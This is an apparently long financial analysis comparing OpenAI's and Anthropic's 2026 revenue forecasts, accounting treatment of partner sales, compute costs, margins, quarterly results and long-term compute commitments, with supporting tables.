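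MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that some advertising agencies complained on LinkedIn that they were not seeing results from the ads, days before OpenAI announced the $1 billion figure. The rate then doubled in about three months, so advertisers as a group kept spending. But many may still be testing the ads, and it will take longer to see whether they keep buying.

The 2030 plan is much more demanding. The $15 per user is probably an old figure, because the planned two billion users would then bring in only $30 billion, while the autumn forecast was $60 billion from new products and free users together. Most of that was to come from free users, which suggests about $25 each. At $25, OpenAI could reach its planned margin with serving costs of $3.75 to $5 per user, close to what it spends now. At $15, costs would have to fall to between $2.25 and $3, even though people tend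 to use ChatGPT more the longer they have it. The plan therefore depends more on how much advertisers will pay than on cheaper computing.

### OpenAI's forecast for 2030

In February 2026, OpenAI expected consumers to remain its main source of revenue. The 2030 figures in the table come from The Decoder. For 2025, only the total and the $2 billion for business products were reported, and the other figures are calculated from the 40% business share.

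| $ billion | 2025 | 2030 | Share of 2030 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Consumers | about 7.9 | 150 | 53% |
| Business products, such as ChatGPT Enterprise | 2 | 70 | 25% |
| Pay-per-use access (API) | about 3.2 | 47.5 | 17% |
| Hardware and other new products | – | 15 | 5% |
| **Total** | **13.1** | **282.5** | **100%** |

Business products and pay-per-use access together make up 42% of OpenAI's projected 2030 revenue, almost the same share as in 2025. OpenAI was planning to increase revenue from both consumers and businesses about twentyfold.

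Hardware was the least certain source of revenue, because OpenAI had no device on sale. The company expected $100 million from hardware and new products in 2026 and $1.5 billion in 2027, and its first device might arrive that spring. A smart speaker was one of several devices in development. If this line earned nothing, OpenAI would lose only 5% of its projected 2030 revenue.

The $150 billion from consumers matters far more. OpenAI was aiming for 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030, about three times as many as in February 2026. Each would have to bring in an average of about $55 a year, up from less than $9 in 2025. The forecast has no separate line for advertising, so the $150 billion presumably includes it. If free users brought in $50 billion, as the autumn plan implies, subscribers would have to pay the other $100 billion. Subscribers seem to have paid roughly $200 each in 2025. At that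 price, OpenAI would need 500 million of them, about ten times as many as in February 2026. The share of users who pay would have to rise from between 5% and 6% to 18%, and OpenAI would also have to attract nearly two billion more people, many of them presumably in poorer countries.

Revenue from business products has to grow even faster, from $2 billion to $70 billion. But OpenAI would not need billions of new users for that, because one company can sign up thousands of employees at once.

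### Whether free users explain the gap

OpenAI's February forecast suggests that free users do not delay its first year of positive cash flow. They cost the company about $4 billion in 2025, half of the $8 billion in cash it burned that year. But OpenAI expected to burn $51 billion in 2029, the last year before its cash flow was due to turn positive. If its user numbers grow steadily towards the 2030 target, it will have about 2.2 billion free users in 2029. At $5 each they would cost $11 billion, and without them OpenAI would still burn $40 billion.

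Each free user would have to cost about $23 a year to account for the whole $51 billion. By then, OpenAI also expects free users to bring in much more than they cost, so its first positive year comes sooner in the forecast because of them. The forecast includes nearly $440 billion for training over five years, most of which OpenAI would spend whoever its customers were.

The customer mix could still matter indirectly if businesses increase their spending faster than consumers do. Anthropic's sales surge in 2026 seems to support this, but selling to businesses was not enough to produce it. OpenAI began the year with the larger business operation, and its total revenue grew much more slowly in the first few months. Anthropic's advantage was a programming tool that businesses wanted more than OpenAI's, and a competitor can copy that tool more easily than it can change its whole customer base.

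### How the mix changed during 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a Wall Street Journal conference on 4 November 2026 that most of the company's revenue came from business customers (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). He also described the first half of the year as difficult. 吕 (2026) writes in *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* that OpenAI lagged behind Anthropic in the business market until it released GPT-5.6 Sol and ChatGPT Work. Business sales overtook consumer sales in the third quarter.

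Other figures support Brockman's statement. OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third, and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the increase to newer models and business products. OpenAI also said that its annualised business revenue doubled in the third quarter. If businesses still provided 40% of revenue in the second quarter, business revenue was $2.7 billion. Doubling that gives $5.4 billion, or 54% of third-quarter revenue, and consumer revenue would have grown only from about $4 billion to $4.6 billion. Within nine months of the February forecast, OpenAI's business share was well above the 42% it had expected for 2030.

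Anthropic still sold mainly to businesses but depended less on a few large accounts. Tully reports that 11,900 customers each brought in more than $100,000 a year by the time of the prospectus, up from 950 at the end of September 2025. But these customers have mostly not promised to keep spending. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage, which also affects when the company can record it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). If customers send fewer requests one month, revenue falls that month, even if nobody cancels.

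OpenAI's business growth soon stalled. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below its internal target. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that gives GPT-6.2's poor reception as one reason. One early tester did not recommend the model over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for programming, although he praised its ability to operate a computer. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that, according to people inside OpenAI, existing customers had not increased their spending.

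Amodei's description of business spending as "less fickle" therefore needs some qualification. OpenAI's revenue was steady in the sense that it stopped growing but did not fall. However, a forecast that depends on rapid growth can fail just as badly if customers stay and spend the same amount. Consumers on a fixed monthly price are less likely to leave over one disappointing model, but they are unlikely to double their spending in three months.

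The clearest remaining difference between the two companies is in free users. OpenAI has hundreds of millions, who cost it money and may or may not become valuable, while Anthropic has relatively few. OpenAI also still earns nearly half of its revenue from consumers, and it has advertising income, which Anthropic does not. The two companies now sell similar products to similar business customers. Anthropic was well ahead in that market in the third quarter, though part of its lead is due to accounting rules. If businesses still made up 80% of its sales, they brought in about $13.6 billion, two and a half times OpenAI's $5.4 billion.

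### Two ways to record the same sale

Many businesses buy AI models through a cloud company they already use, such as Amazon or Microsoft, and the cloud company keeps part of the price. The AI company can record the full price as revenue and treat the cloud company's share as an expense, which accountants call gross reporting. Under net reporting, it records only the part it receives.

The companies cannot simply choose the more flattering method. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), accounting professor Francine McKenna says the method depends on which company is the principal. The principal controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the service, while the agent earns only a commission or fee. McKenna adds that two companies with the same business model can still reach different conclusions.

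Anthropic considers itself the principal and treats Amazon, Google and Microsoft as distributors. It reports the full price as revenue and includes their share in its sales and marketing costs. Its prospectus uses the same method, according to *Anthropic, First Read* (Collins, 2026). OpenAI considers Microsoft the principal for sales through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, because Microsoft controls the service and has rights to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI records only the 20% of those sales that it receives.

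OpenAI reports its own sales gross. As of March 2026, it paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue and reported that revenue before deducting the payment. The table uses the example of a customer spending $100. For Anthropic's partners, it uses their average share of 16%, from *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

| $ | Anthropic, direct | Anthropic, through a cloud company | OpenAI, direct | OpenAI, through Azure |
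|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Customer pays | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Revenue recorded | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Paid to the partner | 0 | −16 | −20 | 0 |
| **Left for other costs and profit** | **100** | **84** | **80** | **20** |

When a sale through Azure adds $20 to OpenAI's revenue, an equal sale through a cloud company adds $100 to Anthropic's. But OpenAI may keep nearly all of the $20 as gross profit, because Microsoft runs the Azure service and presumably pays for the chips.

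The choice of method changes a company's revenue and gross margin, but not its operating profit or cash flow. Suppose Anthropic spends $40 on compute to serve the $100 sale. With gross reporting, its gross margin is 60%, because the $16 counts as marketing. With net reporting, its revenue is $84 and its gross margin is 52%. In both cases, $44 is left for other expenses. Gross reporting can therefore make Anthropic's revenue and margins look higher, but it cannot explain why Anthropic expected positive cash flow two years before OpenAI.

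Net reporting would reduce Anthropic's total revenue only modestly. Sales through partners made up half of its 2025 revenue, so deducting the partners' 16% share of those sales would have lowered the total by 8%. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios the reduction would be 6% to 10%. In early September, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion and OpenAI's about $40 billion. Net reporting would have narrowed the gap from $25 billion to between $19 billion and $21 billion.

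### The missing $20 billion

In late September 2026, several news organisations reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $70 billion. On 8 October, the Financial Times, citing documents shared with OpenAI's backers, put it at close to $50 billion. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* described this as $20 billion less than investors "had been led to believe".

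The difference came mainly from accounting. In *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, Mills (2026) reports that OpenAI had "grossed up" its revenue to $70 billion because investors wanted a figure they could compare directly with Anthropic's. The $50 billion figure used OpenAI's usual method. This explanation comes from unnamed sources, who may have wanted to protect the company.

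OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion shows that the $70 billion cannot have been annualised revenue in OpenAI's usual sense. An annualised $70 billion would mean about $5.8 billion in September alone, leaving about $2.1 billion each for July and August. That is less than OpenAI averaged per month in the second quarter, which is hard to believe when its sales were growing quickly. An annualised $50 billion is plausible, because it would mean about $4.2 billion in September and an average of $2.9 billion in the other two months.

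It is less clear whether partner sales could add as much as $20 billion. If OpenAI records 20 cents of every dollar its partners sell, customers would have to spend about $25 billion a year through those partners, which is half of OpenAI's annualised revenue. This is possible, given how many companies use Azure, but no published figure confirms it. Reuters' source said only that the discrepancy "mainly" came from the comparison, so other adjustments may also have contributed.

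The investors who asked for a comparable figure presumably understood the number they received, but people who read about the $70 billion in the press did not, and some of them may have been deciding whether to buy shares in OpenAI's suppliers. Some headlines wrongly suggested that OpenAI's sales fell by $20 billion in October, but the company had let a much larger figure circulate for about two weeks without publicly explaining it.

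The choice of method also greatly changes how the two companies compare. With full partner sales included, OpenAI's $70 billion is roughly equal to Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue of about $68 billion. After deducting the partners' share from both, OpenAI has $50 billion and Anthropic about $63 billion. Anthropic's September figure was probably higher, since its revenue grew during the quarter. The full totals are better for judging how much customers spend on each company's models, but the lower ones are more useful for judging when a company can pay its own bills, because neither company can spend its partners' share.

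OpenAI had also expected to reach $70 billion by the end of 2026, apparently using its usual method, so the two figures are easy to confuse. The total was still $50 billion at the end of November and would need to grow by 40% in a month to reach $70 billion.

Even the $50 billion figure is hard to interpret. In March, The Information reported that OpenAI annualized its revenue by multiplying four weeks of it by 13. Anthropic did the same for pay-per-use sales, but multiplied the monthly value of subscriptions active on a given day by 12. In December, Landymore described OpenAI's method as combining active subscriptions with a projection of usage, which is closer to Anthropic's. OpenAI may have changed its method, or one of the descriptions may be wrong. OpenAI declined to comment when Fortune asked how it calculates the figure.

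## Computing costs, margins and the results so far

Both companies spend more than half of their revenue on compute, however they record sales. In February 2026, both had just missed their gross margin targets because serving customers had cost more than they expected. By the autumn, both were also spending about 50% more than they had planned for 2026. Anthropic could afford this because its revenue had grown far beyond its best-case forecast, but OpenAI's revenue was only slightly ahead of its forecast.

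### Gross margins in 2025

In *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Are Missing Their Own Margin Forecasts*, a newsletter from The Information, Muppidi (2026) compared the companies' margins with their targets. Anthropic's 2025 figures are its own estimates from December 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gross margin, 2024 | 40% | −94% |
| Target for 2025 | 46% | about 50% |
| Gross margin, 2025 | 33% | 40% |
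| Inference costs, 2025 | $8.4 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Increase since 2024 | fourfold | more than threefold |

OpenAI's gross margin fell, while Anthropic's improved greatly after a year in which it spent almost twice its revenue on serving customers, though by less than the company had hoped. Muppidi is therefore wrong about Anthropic when he writes that both margins worsened as more people used the services.

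In summer 2025 OpenAI had forecast $6.6 billion of inference costs for the year. The extra $1.8 billion is about 14% of its revenue, enough to explain the whole 13-point miss. OpenAI's own decisions probably added to the overrun, along with the emergency purchases of capacity. It launched the video generator Sora and models that reason at length before answering, which need much more computing than ordinary text. It also released demanding features, such as GPT-4o's image generation, before setting any usage limits. The average price of renting compute fell during the year, so heavier use must have outweighed the savings. The reason for Anthropic's overrun is unclear.

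### Free users in the margin figures

The 33% and the 40% are not comparable, because OpenAI's figure includes the cost of free users and Anthropic's does not. OpenAI spent $4.5 billion on inference for paying customers and $3.9 billion on inference for everyone else. A 33% margin means costs of about $8.8 billion, so it has to include both groups. Anthropic's 40% margin on revenue of $4.5 billion means costs of $2.7 billion, the same as its inference estimate. With free users included, Anthropic's margin was about 38%, slightly better than OpenAI's 33%. Without them, its 40% was far below OpenAI's 63%. The margin that includes free users is more useful for judging when a company can pay its bills, since those bills include the free service.

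OpenAI also tracks its "compute margin", which Fortune (2025) describes as the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users. It rose from roughly 35% in January 2024 to 52% at the end of that year and 70% in October 2025.

That improvement casts some doubt on OpenAI's 40% gross margin for 2024. Revenue that year was $3.7 billion, according to Zitron, so a 40% margin implies costs of about $2.2 billion. But at a compute margin between 35% and 52%, serving paying customers alone would have cost $1.8 billion to $2.4 billion. That leaves little or nothing for free users, who already far outnumbered paying ones. The 40% figure may therefore have excluded much of the cost of serving free users. If so, the fall to 33% is partly due to a change in what OpenAI counted.

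OpenAI's audited accounts show a cost of revenue of $7.5 billion in 2025, which would give a gross margin of about 43%. That cost is less than the $8.4 billion inference bill, so OpenAI presumably records part of the bill elsewhere. It could plausibly count that part as sales and marketing, since free service attracts customers and spending in that category rose fivefold in 2025 to $5.7 billion. Moving the cost there raises the gross margin but doesn't change operating profit.

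### What the companies planned to spend in 2026

The table compares OpenAI's February forecast with Anthropic's January forecast. OpenAI's training and revenue figures come from The Decoder, and its inference figure comes from Muppidi. Anthropic's figures come from *Claude and ClawdBot Ignite AI Agent Frenzy!* and use its most optimistic revenue forecast.

| 2026 plan, $ billion | OpenAI | Anthropic |
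|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 30 | 18 |
| Training | −32 | −12 |
| Inference | −14 | −7 |
| **Left for staff and everything else** | **−16** | **−1** |
| Training as a share of revenue | 107% | 67% |

Neither company expected its sales to cover the costs of training and inference, let alone staff. This was true for Anthropic even in its best case, and Anthropic's real shortfall would have been slightly larger because the $7 billion is for paying users only.

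OpenAI planned to spend $20 billion more on training than Anthropic planned to. That difference equals 80% of the $25 billion in cash that OpenAI expected to burn in 2026. With Anthropic's training budget and the same revenue, OpenAI would have burned about $5 billion, though its revenue might soon have dropped if its models had fallen behind.

OpenAI's inference plan also depended on costs growing more slowly than revenue. In 2025 its revenue more than tripled, but its inference costs quadrupled. For 2026 it expected revenue to grow by 130% and inference costs by only 68%, which would raise its gross margin to about 53%.

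OpenAI expects to spend roughly $85 billion on inference in 2030, with a gross margin of about 67%. About $5 billion of that spending, or 6%, would go on free users, compared with nearly $5 billion in 2026. If OpenAI reaches its target of 2.75 billion weekly users and 500 million of them subscribe, each free user would cost about $2.30 a year, roughly half the 2025 figure. Cheaper computing could achieve that, but only if OpenAI keeps the savings instead of using them to give free users better models, as it has tended to do.

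### Anthropic's results by quarter

Anthropic's first prospectus covered 2026 only up to June, and an amendment on 2 November added the third quarter. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the quarterly accounts are unaudited. These accounts are still much better evidence than leaked forecasts.

The figures below come mainly from Sacra's *Anthropic* and from Tully. Subtracting the published totals from one another gives the missing quarters.

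| $ billion | Oct–Dec 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 2.0 | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | about 3.0 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | 0.69 | 1.40 | 2.08 | 1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | – | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Adjusted operating margin | – | −13% | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic calls its revenue per dollar of compute "compute efficiency". Tully gives the ratio for late 2025 as 0.69 but also writes that Anthropic collected 67 cents per dollar, which is probably a slip. The second-quarter ratio is consistent with the revenue and compute costs for those months.

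The ratio tripled in six months because revenue rose nearly sixfold while compute spending did not quite double. More efficient models may have helped, but Anthropic also had more customers that spring than it had the capacity to serve well. A company in that position earns a lot of revenue from each chip, partly by offering worse service. The ratio of 2.08 may therefore be hard to sustain even if compute prices don't rise.

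Sacra warns that this ratio is not a gross margin, because the compute figure includes training, but it can be used to estimate a rough minimum. If all of the second quarter's compute had gone to serving customers, Anthropic would have had 52% of its revenue left after paying for it. Some of that compute was for training, so the true margin was probably higher, unless serving customers involves large costs besides compute. The same calculation gives 42% for the third quarter. Both figures are above the 40% margin that Anthropic expected for 2025.

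It is difficult to say how much higher the margin was. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives that figure for the first half of the year. Kahn's figures for the same months, $9.7 billion for research and $2.4 billion for serving customers, add up to $12.1 billion, so at least one of them must include other costs, such as staff. If $2.4 billion was the full cost of serving customers, Anthropic's gross margin was about 85%, which would be extraordinary for an AI company. The true figure may well be lower. Anthropic also counts the cloud companies' share of its sales as a marketing expense, which raises its reported gross margin.

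Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was about $655 million above the $10.9 billion it had forecast to investors that spring, and its operating profit was $415 million above the forecast of $559 million. If nothing else had changed, about 63 cents of each extra dollar of revenue became profit, close to the 67% gross margin in Amodei's examples. Anthropic had already paid for its staff and training, so the extra sales added little cost beyond inference.

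In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion, an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion and free cash flow of about $3.45 billion, more than twice the profit. If advance payments from customers or unpaid bills caused the difference, some of that cash is for services Anthropic will have to provide, or bills it will have to pay, in later months.

### Why Anthropic made a loss again in the third quarter

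Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, but its operating expenses grew by about 65%, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, turning an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. Before the amendment appeared, Bloomberg had reported revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted margin of 11%, and Mowshowitz repeated those figures. The filed results are slightly better, with revenue of $17.0 billion and an adjusted margin of 15%, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

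Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to $5 billion spent on compute under short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than its multiyear ones, and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity.

The donation charges and the extra cost of short-term compute contracts are each large enough to explain the $567 million loss. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The short-term contracts would need to cost only about 13% more than the multiyear ones for the difference to exceed the loss, and the premium was probably well above that. If it matched the 48% increase in chip rental prices that The Decoder reported in the spring, it would have cost Anthropic about $1.6 billion.

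The expensive short-term contracts made up about half of Anthropic's compute spending in the quarter. Anthropic needed them because it had ordered capacity cautiously, but it could easily afford them and still made an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion. It expects to replace them with cheaper long-term capacity as new data centres open. If that happens and demand holds up, margins should improve. But Anthropic would lose the main advantage of short-term contracts, which is that it can stop renting chips when it no longer needs them.

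Price cuts also seem to have contributed noticeably to the fall in the margin, although Anthropic attributes it mainly to short-term compute. Anthropic estimates that discounts and lower prices for new models reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If customers had used just as much at the old prices, the adjusted margin would have been about 18%, nearly as high as in the second quarter. This is an upper estimate, because they would probably have used less.

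### The $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 is one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded, according to Nolan. Nearly all of it, $72.4 billion, came from the rising value of its convertible notes.

For example, a company borrows $1 billion and lets the lender exchange the loan for 10 million shares, worth $100 each at the time. If the shares rise to $250, the lender can exchange the loan for shares worth $2.5 billion, so the loan is worth at least that much. Until the exchange, the loan is a debt, and under the accounting method Anthropic uses, the company has to report it at its current value. The reported debt therefore grows by $1.5 billion, and the company records a loss of the same amount, though no money has left the company. When the lender takes the shares, the debt disappears, and later rises in the share price cause no further losses.

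Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May, about two and a half times as much. If the notes were worth about $47 billion in February, or an eighth of the company, the same proportional rise would produce the whole $72.4 billion charge. This estimate is rough because the accounts depend on the value at the end of June.

The loss reflects a real cost to Anthropic's other shareholders, who will own less of the company because it promised shares at an old, low price. But the loss doesn't show whether selling AI covers the cost of making it. If Anthropic's valuation had fallen because its business did badly, the notes would have lost value and the company would have recorded a gain.

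In the third quarter, similar charges made up $21.9 billion of a $23.3 billion net loss. The fourth quarter may bring another very large charge, because any notes that were still debt just before the listing will have risen in value with the company. Sacra values the company at $1.5 trillion, over 50% more than in May. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) estimated a share price of $70 to $78, and a day later Anthropic (2026) set it at $83. Mowshowitz considers the notes effectively converted, so these losses should soon stop.

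### Has Anthropic broken even?

The answer depends on the measure and on the period.

| $ billion, 2026 | First half | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adjusted operating profit | +1.6 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Operating profit or loss | −0.7 | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| Cash from operations | +3.9 | +2.7 | +6.6 |
| Free cash flow | +3.45 | – | – |
| Net profit or loss | −80.7 | −23.3 | −104.0 |

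Anthropic has broken even on adjusted operating profit and on cash from operations in both periods. Its free cash flow was positive in the first half. It broke even on operating profit only in the second quarter, and would need an operating profit of about $1.3 billion in the fourth quarter to break even for the year. It has not broken even on net profit.

Anthropic is about two years ahead of the 2028 forecast on cash flow, the measure the forecast used. Cash flow is also the most favourable of the standard measures, partly because, like adjusted profit, it excludes pay in shares. That pay was roughly $1.1 billion in the third quarter, judging by the difference between the adjusted and unadjusted results after subtracting the donation charges.

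Anthropic warns in its prospectus that costs will rise and "our losses will continue". Companies routinely include such warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, and this one does not specify a measure of loss or a year. But it is more than a formality, because Anthropic has signed contracts for much larger compute payments in future years. It made an operating loss while demand exceeded its capacity, and could easily make a bigger one if demand weakened.

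### OpenAI's third quarter

OpenAI has not filed a prospectus, so its 2026 results come from investor documents that The Wall Street Journal saw. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives the main figures. In the table, costs are the sum of revenue and the adjusted loss.

| $ billion | Second quarter | Third quarter | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 6.7 | 10.0 | +3.3 |
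| Costs, excluding pay in shares | 16.8 | 20.9 | +4.1 |
| **Adjusted operating loss** | **−10.1** | **−10.9** | **−0.8** |
| Adjusted operating margin | −150% | −109% | |

OpenAI's loss grew by $800 million, or 8%, from the second quarter to the third, while its revenue grew by almost half. It lost $1.09 for each dollar of sales in the third quarter, down from $1.50 in the second, so its margin improved by 41 points.

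OpenAI's improving margin does not by itself show that the company is moving towards break-even. Between the two quarters, it added $3.3 billion of revenue and $4.1 billion of costs, or about $1.24 of cost for every extra dollar of sales. If it kept adding both at that rate, its margin would continue to improve towards −24%, but its loss in dollars would grow every quarter. Anthropic added about 94 cents of cost per extra dollar over the same period, also on the adjusted measure. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, and much of OpenAI's new spending is for models and data centres that it expects to bring in revenue later.

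The adjusted loss also excludes $2.6 billion of stock compensation, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it, OpenAI's operating loss was about $13.5 billion, or 135% of revenue, compared with 3% for Anthropic. Stock compensation equaled 26% of OpenAI's revenue and about 6% of Anthropic's.

The accounting treatment of partner sales explains only a little of this difference. If OpenAI's quarterly revenue were 40% higher, as its annualised revenue was in the version investors asked for, its loss would still be $10.9 billion and its adjusted margin would be about −78% instead of −109%.

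An operating loss differs from cash burn, as 金融界 also points out, but for OpenAI the two seem close in 2026. The company expects to burn $45 billion this year, or about $11 billion a quarter, similar to its adjusted losses in the second and third quarters. In 2025 unpaid bills helped keep its cash burn far below its operating loss, but such timing differences no longer appear to reduce the burn much. OpenAI may be paying off older bills, paying suppliers in advance or buying more equipment.

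### The results against the forecasts

OpenAI does not appear to have given investors a 2026 forecast for adjusted operating profit in February, so revenue and cash flow are the best measures for comparison. The table's last column assumes that Anthropic's fourth quarter only matches its third. For OpenAI, it uses the company's latest forecast, reported in December 2026.

| 2026, $ billion | Forecast early in the year | First nine months | Likely full year |
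|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI's revenue | 30 | 22.4 | 35 |
| OpenAI's free cash flow | −25 | – | −45 |
| Anthropic's revenue | 18 (best case) | 33.2 | 50 |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 19 | 18.8 | 29 |
| Anthropic's cash from operations | – | +6.6 | +9 |

OpenAI's nine-month total includes the $5.7 billion in first-quarter revenue that Sacra reported. To reach the forecast of $35 billion for the year, OpenAI needs about $12.6 billion in the fourth quarter, or roughly three months of revenue at an annualised $50 billion. The forecast therefore looks realistic even if sales stay flat.

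OpenAI is burning more cash than it forecast because its spending has risen, even though it expects to beat its revenue target by $5 billion, or 17%. Its February forecasts implied payments of about $55 billion in 2026, and that figure has since risen by 45%, to about $80 billion. OpenAI has not published a breakdown of the extra $25 billion. Most of it is probably compute, because that was already by far its largest cost and the company raised its long-term compute plans several times during the year. It also cut prices to win customers, so it has to serve more usage for each dollar it earns.

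Anthropic overspent by a similar proportion. By the end of September it had used almost its whole compute budget for the year, and at the third-quarter rate it will exceed the budget by about 50%. The two overruns aren't exactly comparable, since OpenAI's figure covers all its payments and Anthropic's covers only compute expenses. But they are close enough to show that Anthropic's better results came from its revenue, which is heading for almost three times its best case, and not from thrift.

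Anthropic will have spent roughly $10 billion more on compute than planned and brought in about $32 billion more revenue than planned, while OpenAI paid an extra $25 billion and brought in an extra $5 billion. Anthropic bought much of its additional capacity at short notice and at high prices, once it already had customers for it. OpenAI commits earlier and expects much of the return in 2027, when it forecasts revenue will triple, so its 2026 results cannot show whether the extra spending was a mistake.

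Anthropic's revenue forecasts were off by much more than OpenAI's, so its results don't show that its forecasters understood the business better. The forecasts were too low, and this happened to produce a profit, as Amodei's theory that profits come from underestimated demand would predict. If revenue had reached the $18 billion best case, the original plan to spend $19 billion on compute would have left Anthropic with an operating loss and probably a cash burn, as it had told investors in January.

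## What each company owes if demand falls short

By November 2026, Anthropic had promised to spend about $900 billion on computing and related infrastructure, although its chief executive had warned throughout the previous winter against ordering too much compute. The risk depends on how much of that spending Anthropic could avoid if demand fell, and on how soon the payments are due. OpenAI has signed contracts of similar size, but it is still spending more cash than it takes in and has published much less about their terms.

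### What Anthropic's totals count

Reporters published several totals for Anthropic's commitments within two months.

| Reported | $ billion | What it counts |
|---|---:|---|
| 29 September | 518 | Deals with six partners over about a decade, from a draft prospectus |
| 27 October | 630 | Seven service contracts and equipment leases in the first public prospectus |
| Late October | 750–800 | Probably the same, plus chips for delivery from 2028 |
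| 2 November | 895.4 | All purchase and lease commitments, running to 2045 |
| 10 November | 900.9 | The same, updated, and repeated in the final prospectus |

The first figure comes from Reuters, as cited in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). Tully gives the $630 billion figure. Kahn puts the total at up to $750 billion, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts it at about $800 billion. The last total comes from *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026).

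The SpaceX deal grew by $36 billion, Microsoft's by $13.5 billion and Google's by $3.4 billion, which together explain nearly half of the $112 billion increase between September and October. The rest came from contracts that the draft total did not include.

The later jump from $630 billion to about $900 billion mostly reflects a change in how the commitments were counted. The October prospectus left the total blank, so reporters added up the contracts it described. Anthropic filled in the total in November. That figure covers commitments of every kind, presumably including the long leases for buildings and power that the shorter lists left out. The total grew by $5.5 billion between 2 and 10 November, the only two dates with comparable figures.

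Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the $900.9 billion by the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

### Which payments Anthropic can avoid

Tully reports that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of the $630 billion, or about $441 billion. The table lists the largest contracts. The yearly averages assume payments spread evenly from October 2026 for the three cloud companies, five-year leases for Broadcom, and full delivery for SpaceX.

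| Supplier | Total, $ billion | Runs until | Average per year, $ billion | Way out |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| Google | 121.3 | July 2033 | 18 | Serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | 110.0 | April 2036 | 12 | Serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | 44.9 | May 2033 | 7 | Serious breach, or capacity never delivered |
| Broadcom (chip leases) | about 161 | five years each | 32 | Apparently none |
| SpaceX | up to 120.5 | 2029 | 37 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

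*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) cites the amended prospectus for the cloud companies' totals, which are minimums. If Anthropic spends less than it promised Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, subject to some adjustments. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) notes that a supplier's breach ends a contract only if the supplier fails to fix it. A fall in demand doesn't release Anthropic from its commitments. However, Anthropic pays only as suppliers deliver the capacity, so it pays later if a data centre is delayed.

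The first four contracts average about $69 billion a year, almost exactly Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Payments will start lower and rise as new capacity arrives. But if sales stopped growing, payments to these four suppliers could eventually equal all of Anthropic's revenue.

SpaceX is the main exception. Its prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), described a deal worth $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 that either company could end on 90 days' notice. The deal has since grown, and Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. However, neither company can give notice until January 2027 on one of the two agreements and March 2027 on the other. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculates that Anthropic could leave the first by early April and the second by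 the end of May. From December until those exits, it would pay at most about $19 billion, under a sixth of the $120.5 billion maximum.

Anthropic seems to pay heavily for this flexibility. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, and in the same three months SpaceX earned $5.0 billion from a customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. If these are the same payments, the expensive compute that helped push Anthropic into an operating loss is also the compute it can most easily give up. But SpaceX can end the agreement too, so if demand stays strong, it could ask for a higher price or take the chips back for its own models.

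Another $213.8 billion, about a quarter of the total, is conditional or can be terminated. Much of this depends on the suppliers, not Anthropic. For example, the deal with the chip company AMD depends on pricing and financing terms, and $34.9 billion of a contract with the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its building.

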